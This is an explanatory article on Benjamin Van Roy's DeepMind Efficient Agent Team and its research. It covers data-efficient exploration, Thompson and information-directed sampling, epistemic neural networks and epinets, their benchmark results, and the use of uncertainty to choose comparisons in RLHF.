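# Benjamin Van Roy and DeepMind's Efficient Agent Team

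## The team, its members and its theory of learning from little data

Benjamin Van Roy is a professor at Stanford University who studies reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting and observing the results. He joined the Stanford faculty in 1998, the year he finished his doctorate at MIT. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, he founded the Efficient Agent Team, located in Mountain View, California. According to his Stanford University page, *Benjamin Van Roy*, it was DeepMind's first research team in the United States, and Google products use its technology to adapt language models to human feedback.

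The team worked on data efficiency, meaning how little data an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Its guiding idea was that an agent should keep track of what it doesn't know and choose its questions accordingly. The researchers developed this idea on problems as simple as choosing between two slot machines, and later applied it to large language models.

Neither the Stanford biographies nor Lessie, a site of professional profiles, gives a founding date for the team. Lessie lists building a new "efficient agent" team with Van Roy among the researcher Ian Osband's DeepMind posts. The core of the group was publishing together by June 2020, when *Hypermodels for Exploration*, by Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues, appeared. That paper has the same six authors as *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), by Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, which is the fullest statement of the group's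 theory.

It is also unclear whether Van Roy still leads the team. He "leads a DeepMind Research team in Mountain View", according to the engineering school's undated page, Stanford University's *Benjamin Van Roy*. The same sentence appears in the university's profile directory, Stanford University's *Benjamin Van Roy*, which lists an award from 2022 and so was edited that year or later. A guest lecturer's biography that was online in September 2025, Deep RL Course's *Benjamin Van Roy*, uses "founded and leads". In November 2026, his own page used only the past tense, saying that he "founded" the team and that it "developed" its algorithms. Yet the team put its name to a paper in March 2026. The past tense could simply describe finished work, so it is not enough to conclude that he has left.

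### Members

Six people repeatedly co-wrote the group's papers with Van Roy from 2021 to 2023: Ian Osband, Zheng Wen, Seyed Mohammad Asghari, Vikranth Dwaracherla, Morteza Ibrahimi and Xiuyuan Lu. The March 2026 paper adds Chute, Jafarnia and Minden. Co-authorship alone does not make someone a member of the team. Chao Qin, for example, wrote *From Predictions to Decisions* with the group, but the author list does not show whether Qin was a member.

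Osband is the only member whose own account of leaving is on record. He told TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast, that he had spent the past few years with the Efficient Agent Team before moving to OpenAI. My Podcast Data dates the interview to March 7, 2024. According to his profile on The Org, he left DeepMind in July 2023 and started at OpenAI that September, and Lessie now lists him as back at Google. These details from third-party profiles are less certain than the move to OpenAI itself.

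### Two coins

The group's theory starts from the bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the outcome of the option chosen. On the TalkRL podcast, Osband described a version with two coins. Coin A has already been tossed a million times, and half the tosses came up heads. Coin B, drawn from a bag, always lands the same way, but the player doesn't know whether that is heads or tails. In each of 100 rounds, the player picks a coin, tosses it, and wins a dollar on heads or loses a dollar on tails.

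On a single toss, both coins have even odds of heads. The uncertainty about coin A is aleatoric, meaning that it is randomness no amount of data can remove. The uncertainty about coin B is epistemic, meaning that more data would remove it, and here one toss is enough. The player should therefore toss B first. If it lands heads, the player stays with B and finishes $100 ahead. If it lands tails, the player loses a dollar and switches to A for the other 99 rounds, which break even on average. This plan earns an average of $49.50, compared with zero for tossing A every round.

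Tossing B to learn from the result is exploration, which means choosing actions or questions for what they will teach and not only for their immediate payoff. An agent could decide exactly how much to explore by writing down every belief about the world and maximizing expected reward over all the ways those beliefs could change. Osband objects that one can write this on a whiteboard but not run it on a problem of any substantial size. Many systems instead take whatever action looks best at the moment and occasionally choose one at random. This takes little computation, but the random actions aren't chosen for what they would teach, and Osband warned that such an agent can take exponentially long to learn.

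Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, is a better compromise. The agent draws one model of the world at random from its current beliefs and acts as if that model were true. In the two-coin game, B lands heads in half of the models the agent draws, so it tosses B in those cases and A in the rest. On average it first tosses B in the second round and earns about $49 over the game, 50 cents less than the best plan.

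Thompson sampling can do much worse than that, because it only picks actions that might turn out to be the best one. Osband's example is a person who is late for a meeting on an unfamiliar floor with 100 rooms. There is a map on the wall, but Thompson sampling never selects it, because the meeting can't be at the map. It opens doors at random instead. Opening the first door gives an average of about 0.08 bits of information about where the meeting is, while looking at the map gives all 6.6 bits needed to locate it.

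Information-directed sampling fixes this by having the agent weigh the reward it expects to lose against the information it expects to gain, so a short detour to the map is worth taking. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested an approximate version with neural networks and found improvements over Thompson sampling.

### Earlier work at Stanford

Much of this theory predates the team. Van Roy and Daniel Russo introduced information-directed sampling in 2014, and their 2016 analysis of Thompson sampling supplied the information ratio, the central measure of the later theory. Osband, who was Van Roy's doctoral student, wrote his 2016 thesis on "deep exploration", where an agent has to take a series of actions before it learns anything.

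*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, a 2016 paper, is the work closest to what the team did later. Osband lists it in *Research Focus* under his own name and those of Charles Blundell, Alex Pritzel and Van Roy. It joined the Stanford line of work to DeepMind's, where Osband had worked since 2015 by The Org's dates. DQN, the deep Q-network, was DeepMind's agent for arcade games, a neural network that takes in recent screen images and estimates the future score from each joystick move. The bootstrapped version uses an ensemble of several separately trained networks, whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. In the simplified form that Lu and colleagues describe, each network trains on the same data with different random disturbances. The agent then picks one network at random and follows it for a stretch of play before picking again. This imitates Thompson sampling, with each network serving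 as one plausible model. Because the agent sticks with its pick, it can carry out a long plan whose only reward is information.

### Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit

In their 2021 paper, Lu and colleagues turned these pieces into a general account of agent design. In a simulator, an agent can play as many games as the computers allow, so the limits are model size and computation. In a real environment, every piece of data takes time or money, and they write that data efficiency "often becomes the gating factor". They saw the need for data efficiency as the main obstacle to extending the successes of reinforcement learning beyond simulation.

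The team takes the history of communications engineering as its model. They credit Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, with the maxim "information first, then computation". In the 1940s Shannon worked out the most information a channel could carry. Codes that reached those limits arrived in the 1960s, and practical versions in the 1990s. They argue that reinforcement learning researchers did the reverse, building algorithms and scaling them up while mostly ignoring what information an agent should acquire and what it should give up to get it. Unlike a communication system, an agent gathers information in order to earn reward, so some bits are not worth acquiring.

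The paper divides what an agent carries from one moment to the next, its agent state, into three parts:

- The algorithmic state is bookkeeping for the agent's own computations, such as which network of an ensemble is in use.
- The situational state is a summary of where the agent is now. For DQN this is the last few screen images.
- The epistemic state is what the agent has learned about its environment. DQN's consists of the network's weights and a store of recent experience.

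The epistemic state matters most for data efficiency, and it must hold more than a single best guess. Suppose an agent stores only its estimate of each coin's chance of heads. A coin tossed a million times and a coin never tossed can both have an estimate of 0.5. If each coin then lands heads, the first estimate should barely move and the second should move a lot, but the agent can't tell the two coins apart from the stored estimates. An agent that does not record how sure it is will learn badly from new data and choose badly what data to seek.

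An agent of limited size cannot keep everything, so the paper introduces the environment proxy, a simplified stand-in for the world that determines what the agent retains. DQN's proxy is, in effect, a table of estimated scores held in a neural network. The agent discards everything else the screen images show. This saves memory, but it means the agent learns only from rewards, and observations usually contain much more information than rewards do.

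The learning target determines what the agent tries to learn. An agent that is curious about everything may spend all its time on trivia. Lu and colleagues cite the "noisy TV" study by Burda and colleagues (2019), in which complex but irrelevant patterns attracted a curious agent and delayed its useful learning. A good target takes a modest number of bits to learn and still allows good decisions once learned. It could be, for example, the best action or one that is merely good enough. The proxy usually has to hold more than the target. For instance, an agent that keeps only its odds on which coin is best has lost the record it needs to revise those odds.

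### The information ratio and the regret bound

The paper measures how well an agent trades reward for information with the information ratio:

$$\Gamma_t = \frac{\Delta_t^2}{(I_t - I_{t+\tau})/\tau}$$

The numerator is the square of the expected shortfall $\Delta_t$. The shortfall at step $t$ is the reward that an optimal policy for the true environment would collect from then on, minus the reward that the same policy would collect if the agent's own action came first. The denominator is the information gained per step over the next $\tau$ steps. Here $I_t$ is the number of bits about the learning target that the agent has yet to get from the environment, given its epistemic state at step $t$. A low ratio means that the agent gives up little reward for each bit it gains.

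In the two-coin example, a player who knew how coin B lands would toss it if it lands heads and toss A otherwise, averaging 50 cents a round. A player who doesn't know averages zero with either coin, so the shortfall is $0.50 and its square is 0.25. Tossing B yields one bit of information about which coin is better, and dividing 0.25 by one bit gives a ratio of 0.25. Tossing A yields no information, so its ratio is infinite. Thompson sampling tosses B half the time, so it gains half a bit on average and has a ratio of 0.5. Information-directed sampling minimizes the ratio, so it tosses B.

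Regret is the total reward an agent can expect to lose, over $T$ steps, relative to an optimal policy. Provided that the agent's remaining uncertainty about its target never grows, Lu and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\mathrm{agent}} \le \sqrt{I_0\,(\Gamma_0 + \Gamma_1 + \dots + \Gamma_{T-1})} + R_{\mathrm{target}}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{agent}}$ is the agent's regret and $R_{\mathrm{target}}$ is the regret of the target policy, the one the agent would follow if it had fully learned the target. The ratios in this formula measure shortfall against that policy instead of the optimal one, and count a negative shortfall as zero.

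The bound splits the agent's loss into the loss from learning and the loss that the target policy still incurs. The loss from learning depends on $I_0$, the number of bits the agent has to learn, and on the information ratio, which determines how much loss the agent incurs to learn them. A designer who chooses a more ambitious target reduces the target policy's loss but gives the agent more bits to learn. If the ratio stays below some fixed level, the loss from learning grows only with the square root of time, so its average per step shrinks.

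For Thompson sampling on an ordinary bandit with ten options and payoffs between 0 and 1, total regret is at most about 107 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.11 a round. Over 100,000 rounds it is at most about 1,073, or 0.01 a round. This guarantee weakens as the number of options grows, but the agent can instead look for the first option within a small margin of the best. If the options are independent draws from the same distribution, the bound then depends on how common such options are and can stay finite however many options there are. The assumption matters because if one option pays and all the others pay nothing, no agent can do better than try them all.

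The horizon $\tau$ in the information ratio accounts for information that arrives late. In the paper's example, an agent follows a path and can, at every step, take a known reward and give up the rest of the path. It learns whether the final reward is one or zero only when it reaches the end. An agent that chose at random at each step would get through twenty steps about once in a million attempts. The authors prove that, for a version of information-directed sampling, regret on such a path grows only with the square root of its length.

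The bound applies to any agent, but it does not provide a way to compute the bits or to store uncertainty in a large network, so a large gap remains between the theory and a usable agent. When reward is a linear function of $d$ unknown numbers and the noise is Gaussian, an exact method exists, but it must maintain about $d^2$ parameters, or a trillion for a model with a million unknowns. For neural networks the usual substitute was an ensemble. Lu and colleagues note that designers seldom used more than ten networks because each one adds computation, and such small ensembles give crude estimates of uncertainty. Dwaracherla and colleagues had shown that other designs could match the behavior of hundreds or thousands of networks with far less computation, and the group went on to develop epistemic neural networks, which are built to express this kind of uncertainty. The theory is also incomplete,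 since one of the paper's results for Thompson sampling in multi-step problems depends on a conjecture that the paper leaves unproven. Osband, speaking in 2024, still called the paper's neural-network experiments a proof of concept.

### From dialogue to human feedback

The paper used conversation as one of its examples in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. Lu and colleagues describe an agent that opens with "How can I help you?", receives a question about replacing a light bulb, and may ask about the wattage before it answers. The agent's messages are its actions, and the user's replies are its observations. They chose dialogue to illustrate delayed consequences because the clarifying question brings no immediate reward and helps only later. In *Research*, Van Roy now names the fine-tuning of large language models as an application in which estimates of epistemic uncertainty can guide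 data gathering.

The usual method for such fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a separate network, the reward model, to score how good a response is, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Osband told TalkRL that these systems are basically bandits, since they optimize one reply at a time and not a whole conversation. Exploration here means deciding which responses to show the raters. A reward model may rate two responses as even because they are about equally good, as with coin A, or because one is much better and the model cannot yet identify which, as with coin B. A rater's answer is far more useful in the second case.

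## Epistemic neural networks: measuring what a model does not know

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) begins with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A neural network predicts which label a random person would choose, and gives each label a probability of 0.5. People may be split over the drawing, in which case more data would not help, or they may all choose the same label and the network has had too little data to learn which one. An ordinary network outputs the same probabilities in both cases, just as coins A and B have the same odds on a single toss.

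The difference appears when the network predicts the labels two people would give the same drawing. A joint prediction gives a probability for several labels together, while a marginal prediction gives a probability for one label alone.

| Labels from two people | If people are split | If data is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit, rabbit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| rabbit, duck | 0.25 | 0 |
| duck, rabbit | 0.25 | 0 |
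| duck, duck | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The usual score for a prediction is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better. Suppose both people say "rabbit". The marginal loss for each label is ln 2, or 0.69, under either model. The joint loss is ln 4, or 1.39, for the model that treats the labels as independent and 0.69 for the model that predicts agreement. If one person says "rabbit" and the other "duck", the first model's joint loss is still 1.39, but the second model's is infinite because it gave that outcome zero probability.

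Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022) show in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning* that the joint loss equals the total loss of a model that predicts one label, is updated on the correct answer and then predicts the next. In the example, the model that predicts that the two labels will match has a loss of 0.69 on the first "rabbit" and zero on the second.

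### Why decisions need joint predictions

Osband and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that a model can make excellent marginal predictions and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses. With two labels, their proof amounts to a game in which a player guesses what two people will call the drawing and wins if exactly one guess is right. Both people will use the same label, but the player doesn't know which. Guessing "rabbit" for one person and "duck" for the other therefore always wins, while guessing the same label twice always loses. A model that treats the labels as independent gives every pair of guesses a 50% chance of winning, so a player who relies on it wins half the time. The gap is largest with two labels; with ten, random guessing already earns 0.9 of the maximum reward.

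*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial example. A service recommends two films out of four to a viewer who belongs to one of two equally likely types. One type almost always likes film 1 and almost never likes film 2, and the other type has the opposite taste, so each film has a 50% chance of being liked. Films 3 and 4 each have a 62% chance. Choosing the films with the highest individual chances leads to 3 and 4, but the viewer dislikes both more than 10% of the time. Recommending 1 and 2 makes it nearly certain that the viewer likes one of them.

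Good joint predictions, by contrast, are enough for good decisions (Theorem 2). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{expected reward lost} \le \sqrt{2\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the amount by which the model's expected joint loss exceeds that of the best prediction anyone could make from the same data. An excess of 0.02 limits the lost reward to 0.2. At an excess of 0.5 the limit is 1, which is no guarantee at all, so the theorem only helps when the predictions are already very good.

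### How the epinet works

An epistemic neural network, or ENN, has an extra input $z$, the epistemic index, drawn at random from a fixed distribution $P_Z$. Its output for an input $x$ is $f_\theta(x,z)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. If the output changes with $z$, more data could settle the matter. If it stays at 50/50 for every $z$, the uncertainty is aleatoric. The joint prediction for $\tau$ labels is an average over $z$:

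$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\int P_Z(dz)\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x_t,z)\big)_{y_t}$$

The softmax function turns the network's outputs into probabilities. Suppose an ENN is certain of "rabbit" when $z$ is positive and of "duck" when $z$ is negative, and both signs are equally likely. Then the pair of labels "rabbit, rabbit" has probability 1 for half the draws and 0 for the rest, which averages to 0.5. Averaging each label's probability before multiplying would give 0.25 and lose the information that the two labels always match.

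An ensemble is an ENN in which $z$ picks one of the networks. The definition also covers every Bayesian neural network, meaning a network with a probability distribution over its weights, and some designs that don't fit that description. One of these is the team's epinet, a small network added to an existing one. In the team's experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it worked as follows:

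1. The base network, an image classifier that the team had already trained and then froze, processes the picture once. This gives its usual output and a set of features, which are the values in its last hidden layer.
2. The computer draws $z$, a list of 30 random numbers.
3. The learnable part of the epinet turns the features and $z$ into an adjustment to the score of each class.
4. A prior network, whose random weights never change, produces another adjustment that also depends on $z$.
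5. The base output plus both adjustments gives the prediction for that $z$.

Drawing another sample repeats only steps 2 to 5. On ImageNet, a thousand passes through the epinet take less than half as much compute as the whole network, while an ensemble of 100 needs 100 full passes.

The prior network makes the predictions vary with $z$ before training. Training then adjusts the learnable part so that the predictions fit the data for every $z$, which cancels the prior network's variation near the training data. Training doesn't constrain the predictions far from the data, so they still vary with $z$ there.

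The base network and the epinet can also train together, with a "stop gradient" that keeps the epinet's errors from altering the base network through the features. The team found that using the stop gradient more reliably produced models that did well on new data.

The training uses an ordinary marginal loss, but Osband and colleagues prove that it can still produce good joint predictions in one setting (Theorem 4). If the data come from a linear model with Gaussian noise, a linear epinet's predictions approach the exact Bayesian answer as $z$ gets longer. The proof also assumes that random noise is added to the training targets, which was not done in the ImageNet experiments. They call the theorem a "sanity check", and it doesn't cover the networks they later tested.

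### Results on the team's own benchmark

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, describe a benchmark in which a random neural network labels points on a plane.

Each method trains on 1 to 1,000 labelled points and then predicts the labels of new ones. The researchers know the network that produced the labels, so they can compare each method with a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The table gives each method's excess loss over that forecaster.

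| Method | Accuracy | Excess loss, one label | Excess loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin MCMC | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each prediction. The group designed the hypermodel in 2020. Langevin MCMC samples many plausible networks and comes closest to exact Bayesian inference, but it needs orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

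All six methods perform similarly on single labels. The two ensembles differ only in that one adds a randomized prior function, a fixed random network, to each member. This addition accounts for the drop from 1.356 to 1.015, and it helps most when training data is scarce. Different starting weights alone evidently don't make the members disagree enough.

When Osband and colleagues added the epinet to the benchmark, it made better joint predictions than a plain ensemble of 100 networks, using a model less than twice the size of one of those networks. The benchmark somewhat favors methods of this type, since the tested networks have the same architecture as the one that generates the labels. But the ranking on joint predictions barely changed when the group varied the generating network's width and activation function.

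### Results on ImageNet

For the ImageNet comparison, the team trained classifiers of four sizes, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-200, and added an epinet to each. It also trained 100 separate copies of ResNet-50 and combined them into ensembles of different sizes. Adding an epinet hardly changed the classification error or the marginal loss, but it gave a far lower joint loss than the 100-network ensemble, with fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's members combined. Results on two smaller image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, were similar. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports the same advantage in joint prediction when the test data differ from the training data.

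The ImageNet ensemble didn't use prior functions. Because those functions helped so much on the Testbed, the comparison can't separate the benefit of the epinet's design from the benefit of having any prior network. The epinet's savings in computation are less doubtful.

### The trouble with measuring joint predictions

A joint loss is informative only if the labels in a batch are related. The labels of ten random photographs usually aren't, so their joint loss is close to the sum of ten marginal losses. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* that this problem arises even in logistic regression, a very simple model. With five or more input dimensions, batches of 10,000 labels were too small to separate the best possible predictor from one that always predicts 50/50 by even a factor of two.

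Their solution, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and draws repeatedly from them to fill a batch of ten. With only one input, a predictor that ignores its input could get a perfect score.

On ImageNet, such a batch contains about five copies of each of two photographs, and all copies of a photograph have the same label. Suppose a model gives two labels equal probability for one of the photographs. Its log-loss on five copies is 5 × 0.693, or 3.47, if it treats them as independent, but 0.693 if it recognizes that they share a label. A model could therefore reduce its loss a lot just by assuming that identical pictures have identical labels, without linking different pictures in any useful way.

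The team acknowledged that a method could "cheat" like this and repeated the test with every copy randomly cropped and flipped. The epinet still won by a wide margin, but two crops of one photograph remain very similar. Osband and colleagues also concede that a method can score very well under dyadic sampling and very poorly on the full joint measure.

Kirsch and colleagues at the University of Oxford make a related objection, that dyadic sampling mostly measures whether a model can update on two fixed examples at a time. They suggest testing models on examples chosen for being informative, which should change the predictions most. They also argue that marginal loss, rather than joint loss, remains the right measure for a model that never updates after training.

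Kirsch and colleagues tried their test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using dropout. They gave the model five more examples and updated its predictions through the joint distribution, without retraining. With informative examples, the update lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, while retraining on the same examples raised it by 2.0. With random examples, the update made no difference and retraining added 1.8 points. This is weak evidence against the epinet, since they didn't test it and dropout had also done badly on the Testbed. But it shows that a method's joint predictions can fail on real images in a way a standard accuracy test would miss.

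### Do better joint predictions give better decisions?

The team tested this directly in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023). The paper measures decisions instead of relying on joint loss alone, though it doesn't cite the Oxford group's objections. Its agents use approximate Thompson sampling, in which each draw of $z$ serves as one plausible model.

The first experiment was a bandit problem with 1,000 options, in which a hidden random network set each option's chance of paying out. Over 50,000 rounds, the epinet agent had lower regret than agents using five other designs, including large ensembles. The researchers then compared each design's regret with its Testbed scores. Designs that were better at joint prediction tended to have lower regret, with a correlation of 0.73, while marginal prediction was almost uncorrelated with regret, at -0.01.

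These figures warrant some caution because the bandit's rewards came from the same kind of random network as the Testbed's labels, and the team had tuned the designs on the Testbed. The correlation also comes from only six designs, each run several times with different random seeds. Three of the six use prior functions, which may account for part of the correlation.

The other experiment used bsuite, a set of small reinforcement learning problems that do not come from random networks. The epinet performed about as well as large ensembles with much less computation. On the hardest exploration problems, only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions succeeded consistently. The quality of joint predictions again correlated with performance, while the quality of marginal predictions was not strongly correlated with it. This is better evidence that the result carries over to other problems,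 although Osband and Van Roy were also among the creators of bsuite.

The experiments also showed that the epinet handled changes in the scale of a problem less well than other designs, because its performance depends on how heavily the prior network's output is weighted. In the earlier ImageNet tests, results had also worsened quickly when this weighting was too high.

### Use by other researchers

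Other researchers have used both the benchmark and the epinet. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) used the Testbed to evaluate a different way of estimating uncertainty, but described the Testbed's tasks as "small-scale and artificial". *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) used joint loss with dyadic sampling as its measure.

Researchers have applied the epinet to quite different problems. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) uses it with Thompson sampling to recommend new content that a service has little data about. *E-PINNs* (2025) adds it to physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy physical equations. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) applies ENNs to exploration in GFlowNets, models that learn to build objects step by step.

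In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of past data and can't explore. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) use an epinet to estimate a range of plausible values for each action, and the agent plans for the worst case in that range. They report that their approach is more robust than ensemble methods. They also warn that training can collapse the range to a single estimate without a safeguard such as a prior or early stopping.

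*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) adds a second random input to the ENN definition to represent aleatoric uncertainty. The method can then choose new data where the model's hypotheses differ, even if they have the same average and spread. It matched or beat every alternative on three benchmarks, but it used an ensemble, not an epinet.

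These applications address new problems and don't repeat the ImageNet comparison, so they support the epinet's usefulness more than its claimed margin over large ensembles. The team's own language-model paper, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), also uses an ensemble, made of 100 small networks with fixed priors on top of one shared model.

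## The 2024 experiment: choosing which responses people should compare

Before working on human feedback, the team used ENNs to choose which examples a language model should learn from. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022), Osband, Asghari and colleagues added an epinet to BERT, a language model with just over 100 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on eight classification tasks from the GLUE language-understanding benchmark. At each step, the agent looked at 40 random examples without their labels and trained on the four whose predicted probabilities varied most with the epistemic index. On average, it matched ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset with half as many labels.

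The agent needed fewer labels because of how it chose examples, since the same epinet did much worse with randomly chosen ones. The researchers also tried simpler rules that pick the examples where the model's probabilities are most evenly split. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, these rules never matched ordinary fine-tuning. An even split can mean the example is ambiguous, like coin A. Ensembles and dropout also reduced the number of labels needed when the agent chose examples by epistemic uncertainty, but they took more computation than the epinet.

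### Prompts and responses as a bandit problem

In RLHF the agent also chooses which responses the rater sees. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a contextual dueling bandit. In a dueling bandit, the player picks two options at a time and learns only which one won. "Contextual" means the situation changes from round to round. Here the prompt is the context, the possible responses are the options, and the rater's preference is the feedback.

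The agent never observes a response's reward directly. It infers rewards from choices using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2:

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73.

In each round, the agent received 32 prompts from a collection of requests for help published by the AI company Anthropic. Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and the agent picked two of them to compare. A human feedback simulator then chose between the two. The team had built the simulator on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained it on real human choices. On new helpfulness data, it predicted people's choices correctly 75.5% of the time. The simulator's own choices were partly random, so much of the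 uncertainty about them was aleatoric, meaning that more data could not remove it. Given the same pair twice, the simulator made the same choice only about 62% of the time on average, roughly what a 75/25 split among raters would produce.

After each round, the agent updated its reward model, a small network that took in Gemini Nano's internal representation of a prompt and response. The ENN version was an ensemble of ten such networks, or particles. A penalty kept each particle close to its own random starting weights, so the particles still differed after training.

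To test an agent, the researchers had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the agent's reward model selected the best one. The win rate was the average probability that the simulator preferred the selected response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. The team used this selection in place of retraining Gemini Nano, which would have taken more computation and had more settings to tune.

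### Four ways to choose a pair

Passive exploration, the standard practice, shows the rater two responses sampled from the language model. It doesn't use what the reward model has learned so far.

Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and favors responses with high scores. It gives each response a weight of $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the score and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a response that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked, and at 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as likely. Low temperatures worked best in the experiment, and very high ones performed about as well as passive exploration.

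The other two methods use the ENN. Infomax draws 30 epistemic indices, calculates how much the predicted preference for each pair of candidates varies between draws, and picks the pair with the highest variance. Suppose every particle gives the first response of a pair a 0.5 chance of winning. The variance is zero, so infomax passes over that pair. If half the particles give 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but every prediction is 0.4 away from it, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16, and infomax would pick this pair instead.

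Double Thompson sampling draws one particle and takes the response that particle scores highest. It then draws again until a particle scores a different response highest, and shows the rater both responses. If 30 tries produce no different response, it picks the second one at random.

The two methods can choose very different pairs. Suppose all ten particles score responses A and B well above C and D. On A against B, half the particles give A a 0.6 chance and half give it 0.4, a variance of 0.01. On C against D, half give C a 0.9 chance and half give it 0.1. Infomax compares C with D, although neither could be the best response. Every particle scores either A or B highest, so an agent using double Thompson sampling will almost certainly compare those two.

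The experiment did not penalize an agent for showing raters poor responses, since the researchers measured the win rate separately. Infomax's disadvantage is that it wastes questions on differences that don't affect which response it will finally select. In terms of the team's 2021 theory, it gathers many bits of information, but too few of them concern a useful learning target.

### Results

Double Thompson sampling performed best on average over five random seeds. It needed roughly 3,000 queries to reach the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration was the best method that used a single reward model, but it fell well short of double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later dropped far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this was because it selected responses for information, whether or not that information was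 useful, though they didn't test that explanation separately.

The tenfold figure depends partly on the win rate at which it is measured. All the win rates eventually leveled off, and once they were nearly flat, a small difference in win rate corresponded to a large difference in the number of queries. "Efficient Exploration for LLMs" attributes the leveling off to the small size of the reward models. Another possible cause is that each agent trained on only its latest 3,200 choices. At 30,000 queries the passive agent was using about a tenth of the feedback it had gathered, while double Thompson sampling had reached the same win rate at about the point where it began discarding old choices. Letting the agents keep more choices might have narrowed the gap.

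The saving also appeared to grow with the amount of feedback. The team speculated that it could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions, but acknowledged that its plots were "not conclusive" about the trend.

To check the uncertainty estimates, the researchers trained a single reward model and an ENN on 40,000 queries each. Their marginal losses were similar, but the ENN had much lower joint loss under dyadic sampling. This matches the team's image results, but the same doubts about dyadic sampling apply, so the win rates are stronger evidence.

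The paper also follows two responses to a single prompt through training. The simulator preferred the first response 57.5% of the time. The Boltzmann agent came to favor the second and never corrected the mistake. The double Thompson sampling agent also favored the second at times, but the upper end of its uncertainty range stayed above 50%, so it had not ruled out the first response. After 40,000 queries, it favored the first. This illustrates how uncertainty can help an agent recover, but it is only one example, and with a preference of just 57.5% the mistake would have mattered little.

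Dwaracherla and colleagues list several limits of their experiment. Their ensemble was a simple design, and they expected other designs, such as those in the team's earlier ENN work, to give better uncertainty estimates for the same amount of computation. They trained only the small networks on top of Gemini Nano, although also adjusting the underlying model can improve performance. They also treated each response in isolation rather than as part of a conversation.

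### Guarantees from other groups

Later theoretical work has bounded the regret of such methods. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove that regret grows only with the square root of time for one form of Thompson sampling. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) gives a bound with the same growth rate for information-directed sampling. That method learns about a simplified surrogate environment, much like the environment proxy in the team's 2021 theory.

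Another approach, optimism, treats uncertain options as if they were good. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) does this with a one-line change to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. But *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that optimistic methods can keep making useless comparisons. In its example, one response has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. An agent that hasn't tried the good response is uncertain how the other two compare with it, so it favors those two. It then compares them with each other, which gives no information about the good one.

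For one such method, they prove that the agent has at least a 16% chance of staying stuck for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the maximum reward to the weight of the KL penalty. This penalty, a usual part of RLHF, discourages the model from moving far from its original behavior. At a ratio of 10, the agent would be stuck for about 11,000 rounds. They solve this by comparing a response from the latest version of the model with one from the previous version. This removes the exponential dependence, though their proof covers only a bandit without prompts.

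Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, question whether deliberate exploration is necessary. They prove that an agent that only acts on its current estimates has regret that grows only with the logarithm of time. The KL penalty makes this possible because it stops the best policy from ruling out any response that the original model might give, so the model keeps trying a range of responses without a special rule.

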